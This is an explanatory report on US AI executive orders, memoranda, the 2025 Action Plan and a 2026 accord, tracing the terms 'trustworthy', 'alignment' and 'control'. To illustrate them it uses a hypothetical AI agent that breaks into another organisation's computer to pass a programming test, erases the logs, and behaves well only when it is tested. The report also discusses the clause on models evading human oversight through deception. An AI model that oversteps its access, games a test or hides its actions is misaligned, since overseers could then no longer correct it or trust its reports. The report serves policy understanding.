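# Alignment, control and trustworthiness in US executive orders and AI action plans

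## What are these documents, and what do their key words mean?

Since 2023, US presidents have set much of the federal government's policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through documents that Congress never voted on. Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 and a national security memorandum a year later. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, released an AI Action Plan in July 2025, and in 2026 signed further orders, his own memorandum and an accord with six technology companies. Most of these documents deal in some way with harm from AI, whether a person uses a system to cause it or the system behaves in a way nobody intended.

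The vocabulary of these documents has changed a good deal in three years. Under Biden, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Under Trump, the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) used "interpretability, control, and robustness". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system does and what people intend. That word is rare in federal texts, though the accord of September 2026 uses it. Readers need to know how much force each text has and what its words mean before they can treat these shifts as evidence about priorities. Several of the words mean one thing to an engineer and another to a lawyer or an auditor.

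### The documents and their legal force

An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. An order has the force of law only if it is based on the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Orders therefore mostly bind officials, but they can also bind private companies where the President has legal authority over them. Biden's 2023 order, for example, placed requirements on some AI developers (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

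A phrase in an AI order is likely to be a compromise among several offices, so it is risky to read it as one person's theory of the technology. By Richards's account, an agency official or another executive officer usually writes the first version of an order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, then circulates it to other agencies, which argue over the "precise wording" and commonly go through at least three drafts. Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the President rarely takes part until the end. John F. Kennedy set the formal procedure in 1962, but presidents have sometimes skipped it without legal consequence.

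A later president can revoke an executive order by issuing another. Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, with Executive Order 14148.

A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to the departments that handle defence, intelligence and related work. Biden's was called a "National Security Memorandum", and Trump's is called a "National Security Presidential Memorandum". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) explains in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* that such directives have the same legal effect as executive orders and outlast a change of president unless a later directive supersedes them. The main practical difference is that the White House need not publish them. Biden's 2024 memorandum has a classified annex and Trump's 2026 memorandum provides for one, so the public text does not contain the whole instruction. The two forms are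 otherwise similar, and the closing provisions of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) twice refer to the memorandum as "this order".

Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25 (the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024), is no longer in force, though it lasted longer than many expected. After the 2024 election, the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that Trump could rescind it on his first day. He did not, and a speaker on a 2025 podcast, Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, still listed it among the Biden policies in place. Trump ended it with NSPM-11, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, dates to June 6, 2026. Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum confirms this. NSM-25 governed national security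 agencies for a little over nineteen months, and the 2023 order it built on was no longer in force for more than sixteen of them.

An OMB memorandum ranks one level lower. The budget office writes it to tell agencies how to manage, use or buy AI. It affects companies indirectly, through the terms on which they can sell to the government. It lasts until OMB withdraws or replaces it. In April 2025, for example, M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which dated from March 2024. Trump's 2026 memorandum treats M-25-21 as current, since it directs officials to keep the rules for national security systems consistent with M-25-21 where appropriate.

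An action plan does not bind anyone by itself. White House staff write it to set out what the administration wants done, and the 2025 plan consists largely of lists headed "Recommended Policy Actions", many of which name an agency to take the lead. White House officials expected these policies to be in effect within six to twelve months, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). A recommendation can gain force through an executive order. For example, the plan recommends that the government contract only with developers of large language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump also issued an executive order that, in Akin Gump's summary, requires agencies to buy only models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. The policy is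 much the same in both, but agency heads must carry out the order, while they can set aside the plan's recommendation. A president does not need to revoke a plan, because it loses its influence when agencies stop working on it or a new plan replaces it.

The accord of September 29, 2026 is even weaker as law. Trump signed the one-page document with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the companies' commitments are voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* states that the accord "is not a new AI law". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the bargain as "police yourselves". A company that walked away would be breaking a public promise, but the accord itself gives no agency a way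 to punish it. The signatories do accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Document | Date | President | Legal force | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order (EO 14110) | October 30, 2023 | Biden | Bound agencies and some developers | Ended January 20, 2025 (EO 14148) |
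| OMB memorandum M-24-10 | March 28, 2024 | Biden | Bound agencies | Ended April 2025 (M-25-21) |
| The 2024 memorandum (NSM-25) | October 24, 2024 | Biden | Bound national security agencies | Ended June 6, 2026 (NSPM-11) |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | April 2025 | Trump | Binds agencies | In force |
| The Action Plan | July 23, 2025 | Trump | None of its own | Current policy |
| The procurement order (EO 14319) | July 23, 2025 | Trump | Binds agencies that buy language models | In force |
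| The June 2026 order (EO 14409) | June 2, 2026 | Trump | Binds agencies; model review is voluntary for companies | In force |
| The 2026 memorandum (NSPM-11) | June 6, 2026 | Trump | Binds national security agencies | In force |
| The renaming order (EO 14434) | September 29, 2026 | Trump | Binds agencies in their own wording | In force |
| The accord | September 29, 2026 | Trump, with six companies | None; a public promise | Current |

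The renaming order directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law permits, and the only documents it covers are "non-statutory" ones. Only Congress can change the legal definition of AI, which is in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter. Biden's 2023 order and Trump's 2026 memorandum both use that definition, which describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Officials have 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence".

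### Alignment, robustness, interpretability and trustworthiness

An example helps to distinguish the key words. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, to pass a programming test. The agent discovers that another organisation's computer holds the answers, breaks in, copies them and gets full marks. Nobody told it to break in or thought to forbid it. The accord covers this sort of case. In the text printed by The Western Journal, the companies promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

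In the statute's terms, the human-defined objective was to pass the test, and the agent met it. The problem here is how the agent met it, and the definition does not cover how a system reaches its objective.

*Alignment* is the degree to which a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, users or society intend. The agent was misaligned because it pursued a high score, while the company wanted to measure its skill. Whether a system is aligned depends on whose intentions it is compared with. If an employee had secretly asked the agent to steal the answers, its behaviour would have matched only that employee's wishes, and the break-in would have been *misuse*, meaning harm that a person does with an AI system.

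The official term nearest to "alignment" is "steerability", which the White House's 2026 memorandum defines as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. A steerable system can still be misaligned. If engineers could have trained the agent not to break into computers but never did, it was steerable but misaligned when it was tested.

In ordinary drafting, lawyers and officials use "align with" to mean "be consistent with". The White House's 2024 memorandum calls for practices that ensure "AI innovation aligns with democratic values", and for international agreements "in alignment with this policy". Neither phrase is about a machine's goals. A rough test is to replace the word with "consistent" or "consistency". "In consistency with this policy" is awkward but keeps its meaning. The same replacement changes the meaning of the accord's pledge to monitor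 the "capabilities and alignment" of models, because "alignment" there refers to a property of the model.

One passage in the U.S. government's Action Plan uses "alignment" in a way that falls between the two uses. It assigns the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". Here the word describes model behaviour, so it is more than legal boilerplate, but it means agreement with a set of opinions. A model that repeats the party line because its developer built it to do so would be aligned, in the researchers' sense, with its developer.

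*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep working properly under unusual inputs or deliberate attack. An agent lacks robustness if it normally leaves other people's computers alone but breaks into one after reading a web page with hidden instructions to do so. In the original case nobody attacked the agent, and it is not clear that robustness failed. The 2026 memorandum defines the term as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". An agent that breaks into a neighbouring machine to keep its score up arguably meets that definition, since robustness preserves whatever behaviour a system already has, good or bad.

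*Interpretability* is research that tries to explain why a model produces the outputs it does. An interpretability researcher would look inside the model for signs that the agent had classified the other computer as off limits before it broke in. If the agent had classified the computer as part of the test, the model needs clearer information about its boundaries. The problem is worse if the agent had classified it as off limits and broke in anyway. Both break-ins would look the same from the outside, and according to the Action Plan, technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", so for now the company might never find out which had happened.

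In federal usage, *trustworthiness* covers a set of properties, such as reliability, safety, security and fairness, that justify relying on a system. A bank that learned how the agent got its full marks would have no good reason to rely on it. An agent that never broke into anything but rejected loan applicants because of their race would also be untrustworthy. Such a broad word is convenient for drafters, but readers can't tell from "untrustworthy" alone which of these failures is meant.

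### Four meanings of "control"

"Control" causes more confusion than any of these, because federal texts use it in at least four senses and rarely stop to mark which.

Human control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, and "loss of control" is the failure of that ability. Among the signs of a dangerous model, the White House's 2023 order lists "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The White House's 2026 memorandum prefers "controllability", by which it means that people can watch how a system runs and what comes of it, and can step in to correct it. In the example, the question is whether staff could see the break-in under way and halt it. If they watched it happen and pulled the plug, they had a misaligned agent under human control. If the agent hid its tracks so that they noticed nothing, they had lost control of it, at least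 for that hour. (The military phrase "command and control" often appears close by, and it mostly concerns authority over people.)

AI control is also the name of a research field. Researchers in it assume that a system's goals may be wrong and look for safeguards that prevent serious harm even if they are. They would ask whether the test machine had any connection to the outside computer, and whether something was watching the agent that could block the attempt. The Action Plan recommends a research programme on "AI control systems", which may well refer to this field, although the phrase could also mean human control in general.

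Export controls limit what companies may ship abroad. In AI, they mainly apply to advanced chips. They determine which countries' developers can buy the hardware to run an agent like the one that broke in, but not why it broke in or who could have stopped it. The Action Plan also uses "control" in this sense in its part on international policy, so a simple count of the word in that document would mix references to chip smuggling with references to model behaviour.

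In auditing, internal controls are a company's own checks that its processes work as intended. The accord uses the term in this sense when its signatories promise "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models". The rest of the accord is laid out like a corporate audit, with an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. After the break-in, an auditor would want to know whether an alarm went off and whether anyone responded. A company could do well on both counts even if its model still tries to break into other computers, as long as its staff catch every attempt.

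## Where did "safe, secure, and trustworthy" come from?

The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in the title of Biden's October 2023 order came from a set of promises that technology companies had made to the White House that July. Trump had already used "trustworthy" in two executive orders during his first term, and the word became part of federal law less than three weeks before he left office. A standards agency then spent two years working out what it should cover.

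### "Trustworthy" in Trump's first term

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) mainly aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI research. It uses "trustworthy" once, in an instruction to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST had 180 days to plan federal work on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". The order defines none of the three adjectives. It focuses more on public trust, which it says the country needs "to fully realize the potential of AI technologies".

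The second order put the word in its title, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government". The body of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) never uses it again. Instead there are nine principles for agencies that build, buy or use AI. Their AI must be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
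- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

"Safe" and "secure" were therefore already paired in December 2020, though the next word was "resilient". The principle on monitoring adds that agencies should be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI whose performance or outcomes depart from its intended use. This is a rule about human control, but the drafters probably had ordinary government software in mind. The order's examples include fraud detection, weather modelling and predictive maintenance, and it excludes defence and intelligence systems. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2020) gave the aims as better services and "public trust in this critical technology".

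Congress was using "trustworthy" at the same time. A March 2020 bill, in the copy posted by the House Science Committee Democrats (2020), called for advances in "trustworthy artificial intelligence across all sectors". It became the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which passed as part of the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill, objecting among other things to the legal protections it left in place for internet companies and its plan to rename military bases. According to LexBlog, the House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day 2021. One of the Act's four purposes, as listed in the U.S. Code, is to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" in both the public and private sectors.

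"Trustworthy" was used in US AI policy before Biden took office, although people often describe it as Biden-era language. Trump vetoed the bill containing the 2020 Act, but he had signed an order with "trustworthy" in its title earlier the same month. The Biden administration didn't add fairness to the word's meaning either, because Congress had listed "fairness" and "bias" among the aspects of trustworthiness in the Act. It is more defensible to say that the word became much more prominent under Biden, when officials applied it to private developers of powerful models and it became more closely associated with equity.

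### The seven characteristics in NIST's framework

The Act gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020) requires the framework to set "common definitions and characterizations for aspects of trustworthiness". Congress named twelve aspects, including safety, security, robustness and interpretability, and allowed for others. "Control" appears in the same section, in a list of safety and robustness topics that NIST may research. All three words of the Action Plan's "interpretability, control, and robustness" were in a federal statute four and a half years before the plan.

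NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after a public request for information, three workshops and two drafts. The framework divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics, and its "Measure" section describes how organisations should assess each one.

| Characteristic | What it means | How organisations should assess it |
|---|---|---|
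| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps meeting them | Demonstrate it in conditions like those of real use; document how far the results carry over to other conditions |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Test regularly; show that the remaining risk is tolerable and that the system can fail safely; track response times to failures |
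| Secure and resilient | The system keeps out unauthorised users and withstands or recovers from attacks and surprises | Evaluate and document both properties |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, its outputs and who made which decisions | Examine and document the risks |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system produced an output and what the output means | Explain, validate and document the model; interpret its output in context |
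| Privacy-enhanced | The system helps to protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Examine and document the privacy risk |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The people responsible for the system address harmful bias and discrimination | Evaluate fairness and bias; document the results |

The original framework gives little more detail than the right-hand column. NIST sets no pass marks, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, declines to prescribe how much risk is acceptable, and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Under the framework, an organisation should document any characteristic it can't measure. Two companies could follow the framework in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

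NIST regards validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and it warns that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It also expects these characteristics to conflict. For example, a more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and the framework leaves the organisation to decide whether accuracy or interpretability matters more.

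NIST's framework is much firmer about systems that present unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones. It tells organisations to safely stop developing and using them until they can manage the risks. But the framework is voluntary, so each organisation decides whether its own risks are unacceptable.

### Which of them would catch an unintended goal?

A validity check could easily miss the problem with the agent that broke into another organisation's computer to get full marks on a programming test. Validating a system means confirming that it meets the requirements for its intended use, and if the only written requirement was to pass the test, the agent met it. The agent would fail if someone had also written that it must leave other people's machines alone. Gathering requirements in advance works for dangers that somebody foresees, and NIST advises teams to do it, giving the example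 "the system shall respect the privacy of its users".

Robustness, which NIST discusses under validity, is a somewhat better test. The framework defines it in almost the same words as Trump's 2026 memorandum, but adds that the system should "minimize potential harms to people" in an unexpected setting. An agent that broke into a computer to keep its score up would have trouble meeting that standard.

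NIST uses "security" to mean protecting an AI system from intruders, so the term mostly doesn't apply here, where the AI system was the intruder. A security evaluation could find the agent perfectly secure.

Safety comes closest. Its definition depends on "defined conditions" that somebody has to specify, but the recommended methods are broader and include real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". The framework's section on managing risk also repeats the 2020 order's three verbs, saying that organisations should be ready to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. These practices would have caught the break-in if staff had been watching the agent's network traffic.

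But they rely on staff being able to see the deviation, and on the system staying off once someone turns it off. A more capable agent might hide its tracks, or behave well whenever it detected a test, so staff would see nothing to correct. NIST warns that laboratory results may differ from results in real use, but presents this as a general difficulty of measurement. It does not discuss a system that causes the difference by behaving differently during tests.

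Explanations might reveal a goal that monitoring misses, but NIST and AI researchers use the relevant terms differently. For NIST, interpretability concerns the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose, while explainability concerns the mechanisms that produced it. AI researchers use "interpretability" for something closer to NIST's explainability. NIST's framework also assumes that perceptions of risk stem from people's inability to make sense of outputs, and it proposes to address this with descriptions suited to the user. But a user could understand every output of the programming agent and still not know that it would break into a computer next week.

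Transparency would help investigators reconstruct the break-in if the records survived. Privacy and fairness reviews would probably miss it unless the stolen files contained personal data or the scores affected how people were treated.

NIST's framework has tools for catching a system that visibly does the wrong thing, but very few for catching one that conceals it. This is understandable, because NIST wrote for every kind of AI, and its examples of specialised versions are for hiring and fair housing. An appendix acknowledges that the "emergent properties of large-scale pre-trained models" make failures harder to predict. NIST's definition of AI also drops the word "human-defined" from the statute's phrase "human-defined objectives", which leaves room for objectives that nobody chose. But NIST doesn't develop the idea in its seven characteristics. The executive summary uses "align" to mean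 bringing people's decisions about designing and using AI, rather than AI systems, into line with "intended aim and values".

### From company promises to the order's title

Congress had used two of the three words together by August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act directed NIST to support work promoting "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" (U.S. Code, *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future*). The full phrase came to prominence on July 21, 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in a document called "Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI". The document grouped the companies' eight commitments under three headings.

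Under safety, the companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would test for dangers including help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, and a model's ability to copy itself. Self-copying was the closest the commitments came to addressing a system acting outside human control. Under security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

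The commitments under the heading of trust were the most varied. The companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publicly report their models' capabilities and limits, study societal risks such as bias and threats to privacy, and build AI that helps with large social problems.

This grouping narrowed the meaning of "trustworthy". In NIST's framework, safety and security are parts of trustworthiness, so "safe, secure, and trustworthy" names two parts and then the whole. The July document instead placed trust beside safety and security, as a heading for disclosure, bias, privacy and public benefit. With that narrower meaning, the phrase is not redundant, and the dangers from a model's own capabilities fall mostly under "safe".

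The White House said in July that it was also preparing an executive order. Three months later Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". The wording and timing leave little doubt about where the title came from.

The order's opening principles, which the U.S. Code reprints, separate the words in a similar way. The first principle is that AI "must be safe and secure", without the word "trustworthy". Trust comes up in the principle on equity and civil rights, which ends with the conditions under which "Americans can trust AI" to advance justice. That principle also cites NIST's framework as a step already taken. Someone who first read the word there could reasonably have assumed it was Biden's own term.

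### What a statute and a standards body add

When Trump revoked the 2023 order, its title lost force too, but NIST's duty to work on trustworthy AI remained because it is set by statute. The agency's director must develop "and periodically update" a framework for trustworthy AI, and only Congress can repeal that requirement. The wider national initiative is due to end ten years after January 1, 2021, but the section on NIST has no end date. Congress also authorised funding for the work, from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025, but none for later years. An authorisation only permits later spending bills to provide the money.

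A drafter who writes "trustworthy" can refer to the seven characteristics in NIST's framework instead of defining the word, and others can build on the same text. Several of the characteristics have definitions taken from international standards. *Incentives or Obligations?* (Fryc) describes state legislatures that point AI developers towards the framework, which gives a voluntary document some legal weight. A draft bill that Representative Ted Lieu wrote for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require federal agencies to use the framework. FedScoop published the draft with the bill number and committee still blank.

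Trump's 2020 order also has support in statute. A provision reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes* directs the director of OMB to consider the order's principles when writing AI guidance for agencies. A president could not remove that provision by revoking the order.

The word "trustworthy" has stronger legal protection than NIST's explanation of it. NIST is now revising the framework, and the 2025 Action Plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST can considerably rewrite its text on fairness, but "fairness" and "bias" remain on the list of aspects of trustworthiness that Congress told it to define. "Alignment" was never on that list and is not among the framework's seven characteristics, so a White House drafter who wanted to use the term in 2023 would have had to define it.

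## How did Executive Order 14110 describe the dangers of advanced models?

According to the opening section of the 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register, "irresponsible use" of AI could worsen fraud, disinformation and biased or discriminatory treatment, take away people's jobs or their say at work, weaken competition and "pose risks to national security". The sentence lists these dangers together without ranking them, and national security comes last.

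Section 1 attributes all of these harms to people using AI badly. It adds that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it, as well as the data it is built on. This explains biased hiring software or a forged video reasonably well, but it fits less well when everyone involved acts in good faith and the system still does something nobody wanted. Sections 2 and 3 address that possibility.

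### The eight principles

In section 2, Biden told agencies to follow eight principles "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". He described dangers of AI in most of them.

| Principle | Main dangers it mentions |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | Biotechnology, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure, misuse, dangerous modifications |
| Innovation and competition | Collusion; dominant firms' use of chips, computing power and data against rivals |
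| Support for workers | Worse jobs, undue surveillance, harmful disruption of the labour force |
| Equity and civil rights | Discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare |
| Consumer protection | Fraud, unintended bias, mistakes in fields such as medicine and finance |
| Privacy and civil liberties | Exposure of personal data; a chilling effect on free speech |
| Government use of AI | Risks from agencies' own systems |
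| Global leadership | AI that worsens inequities or threatens human rights |

The principle on safety and security comes closest to alignment researchers' concerns. It calls for testing to help ensure that AI systems "function as intended" and are "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications", so it treats unintended behaviour and misuse as separate problems. It also mentions "AI's opacity and complexity", which interpretability researchers study. But its examples of the "most pressing security risks" are biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers", and don't include a system that pursues the wrong goal.

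Biden backed the order's principles with very different tools, though they look equal in the text. He promised to enforce existing consumer protection laws and add "appropriate safeguards" against fraud and bias, and to adapt job training for workers. According to the Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter*, OMB finalised a memorandum on the government's own systems in March 2024. Section 4.2 of the order requires developers to report only on models that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. None of the order's examples of a dangerous model involves jobs, bias or fraud, though a lawyer could perhaps stretch "national economic security" to include mass unemployment.

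### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

The order calls these models "dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" is an older term for goods with both civilian and military uses.

Section 3(k) first defines such a model as one trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data and nobody has to label the data by hand. The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts, so even an excellent chess program would not qualify.

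The model must also show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" of the kinds just mentioned, or be easy to modify so that it does. A harmless model therefore qualifies if a little retraining would make it dangerous, and safeguards that stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities don't exempt a model. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, explained why when he and his colleagues annotated the order three days after its release. Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one often costs a few hundred, and people can easily train the safeguards away.

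The definition then gives three examples of dangerous tasks. They follow the words "such as by", so the list is open.

The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, an evaluator would need to compare how far an untrained person could get with the model and how far the same person could get without it. The order doesn't define "substantially", so it sets no threshold for that difference.

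The second danger is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets. "Enabling" suggests that a person is running the operation. But the same skill would also help the agent that, without being told to attack anything, broke into another organisation's computer to pass its programming test.

The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

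### Why the evasion clause is about misalignment

Executive Order 14110 does not specify who would be evading "human control", but the phrase makes more sense if it is the model. Conceivably it could be a person, such as a trader who uses a model to hide losses from a regulator, but "human control" would be an odd phrase for that because the trader is human too.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) supports this reading. Published in July 2023, three months before the order, it lists four examples of dangerous capabilities in advanced models. One is "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", which is nearly the order's wording. Anderljung and colleagues explain in a footnote that if future systems develop both "the ability and the propensity to deceive their users", controlling them could be extremely hard. They consider it unclear whether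 models will develop that way, but think it would be rash to dismiss the possibility.

The order and the paper could both have drawn on the same earlier discussions, so the match does not prove that White House staff copied the paper. The drafting history is also disputed. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that staff at the think tank RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Cruz also wrote that a RAND spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The evasion clause is in section 3, so the Politico report would not settle who wrote it.

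The clause describes a misalignment worry because deceiving overseers has little point unless the system is doing something they don't want. Suppose the programming agent breaks into the other computer and then deletes the log entries that record the break-in. The deletion is useful only because the staff would have stopped the agent if they had known.

The order's definition of AI assumes "human-defined objectives". An agent that hides evidence of what it did can still fit this definition, because its aim can be to pass a test that its company set.

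Still, the order covers only ability, while Anderljung and colleagues wrote of both ability and propensity. Its definition depends on whether a model performs well at dangerous tasks. A model that could fool its overseers would meet the definition even if it never tried to, and a model with bad goals but no talent for concealment would not meet this part of it. This is workable in a legal text, since evaluators can test a model's abilities more easily than its inclinations. Because the drafters wrote about a skill and left out the goals that would make it dangerous, they could describe the danger without the word "alignment."

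Scharre thought all three dangers in the definition were "somewhat speculative" in November 2023, though he saw early signs of such abilities in the best models of the time.

### Red-teaming and behaviour nobody foresaw

Section 3(d) defines "AI red-teaming" as organised testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The testers act as adversaries and look for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations, and risks from misuse.

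The phrase about unforeseen behaviour matters most for alignment. Because the definition lists misuse separately, the phrase must cover behaviour that doesn't depend on a bad user. It also applies when nobody has written a rule against the behaviour in advance. A red team that gave the programming agent a hard test, with a poorly guarded computer within reach, might well catch the break-in. The definition doesn't specify who decides what is "undesirable", but in practice it would usually be the developer, whose staff often work alongside the testers.

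Racial bias in a chatbot's answers falls under the same definition as a hidden attempt to escape oversight. Companies could therefore do a lot of red-teaming without looking for deception at all. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines on red-teaming, and in the meantime it listed the kinds of results that companies had to report:

- help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
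- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- the use of software to "influence real or virtual events"
- any sign that the model could copy or spread itself

Weapons and cyber operations carry over from the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but deception does not. Self-replication is related, because a model that copies itself to other machines is harder to switch off. But a model can mislead its overseers without copying itself.

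The rest of section 4 also had no subsection on models that evade human control. One subsection covered weapons and called for a Homeland Security evaluation, a National Academies study and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Another covered cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Energy Department had to build tools to evaluate nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats "at a minimum". The evasion clause helped define which models were dangerous, but the order gave officials no specific task to address evasion.

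### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so. The companies had to report on an ongoing basis:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those weights
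- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

The order required companies to report on their tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on how regulators can use compute thresholds, finds that it did not require them to conduct red-teaming or adopt security measures. The paper argues that the reporting requirement would push companies to do both anyway, because having nothing to report would look irresponsible.

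Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for legal authority. The Act lets a president prepare industry to supply the national defence, and it authorises the government to collect information for studies of the industrial base. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department explained how the Act could apply to AI labs. Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI, it argued, and will want the most powerful models. The department said the government therefore needs to know which models exist and whether they are safe, reliable and hard to attack, and to prepare for adversaries who use such models against it.

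By this reasoning, an unpredictable model is dangerous partly because it is a faulty component. The rule warns that products built on such models could cause "dangerous accidents" and that the government could not use those products where the margin for error is small. The argument is a bit roundabout, but it gave the department a statutory reason to ask about unintended behaviour as well as misuse.

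Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline. A rule proposed in September 2024 would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to declare training runs planned for the next six months and answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. The department would have kept the answers confidential. The rule repeated the order's evasion clause word for word.

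### A training run above and below the threshold

Officials cannot easily tell whether an unfinished model will be good at deception, so the order used computing power as a proxy. Until the department set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A computing cluster counted as large if it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and met a network speed requirement.

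Tim Fist, another of the CNAS commentators, estimated that a cluster exactly at that limit would need around 50,000 of the best chips of 2023. Because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, he assumed that they would run at about 30 per cent of their theoretical maximum speed. The cluster would then perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ per day.

After 30 days of training, the company would have used about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations and would have to report the cluster but not the model. After 45 days, it would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and would have to report the model too. It would cross the limit for reporting a model after about 39 days, close to Fist's estimate of 40. If it trained on biological sequences instead, it would cross the lower limit in under an hour.

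With half as many chips, the company could train the same model in 90 days. The cluster would then be too small to report, but the company would still have to report the model. The counting method also matters. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add a third, which the proposed rule counts as two operations. If the company counted this as one, it would put the 45-day run at roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations and wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report.

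The order's computing-power threshold does not measure danger. A model on day 38 of training is almost the same as on day 40, even if it crosses the threshold in between. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls computing power a "very crude proxy" for risk and defends it only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. On that view, the order was right to require only reporting above the threshold.

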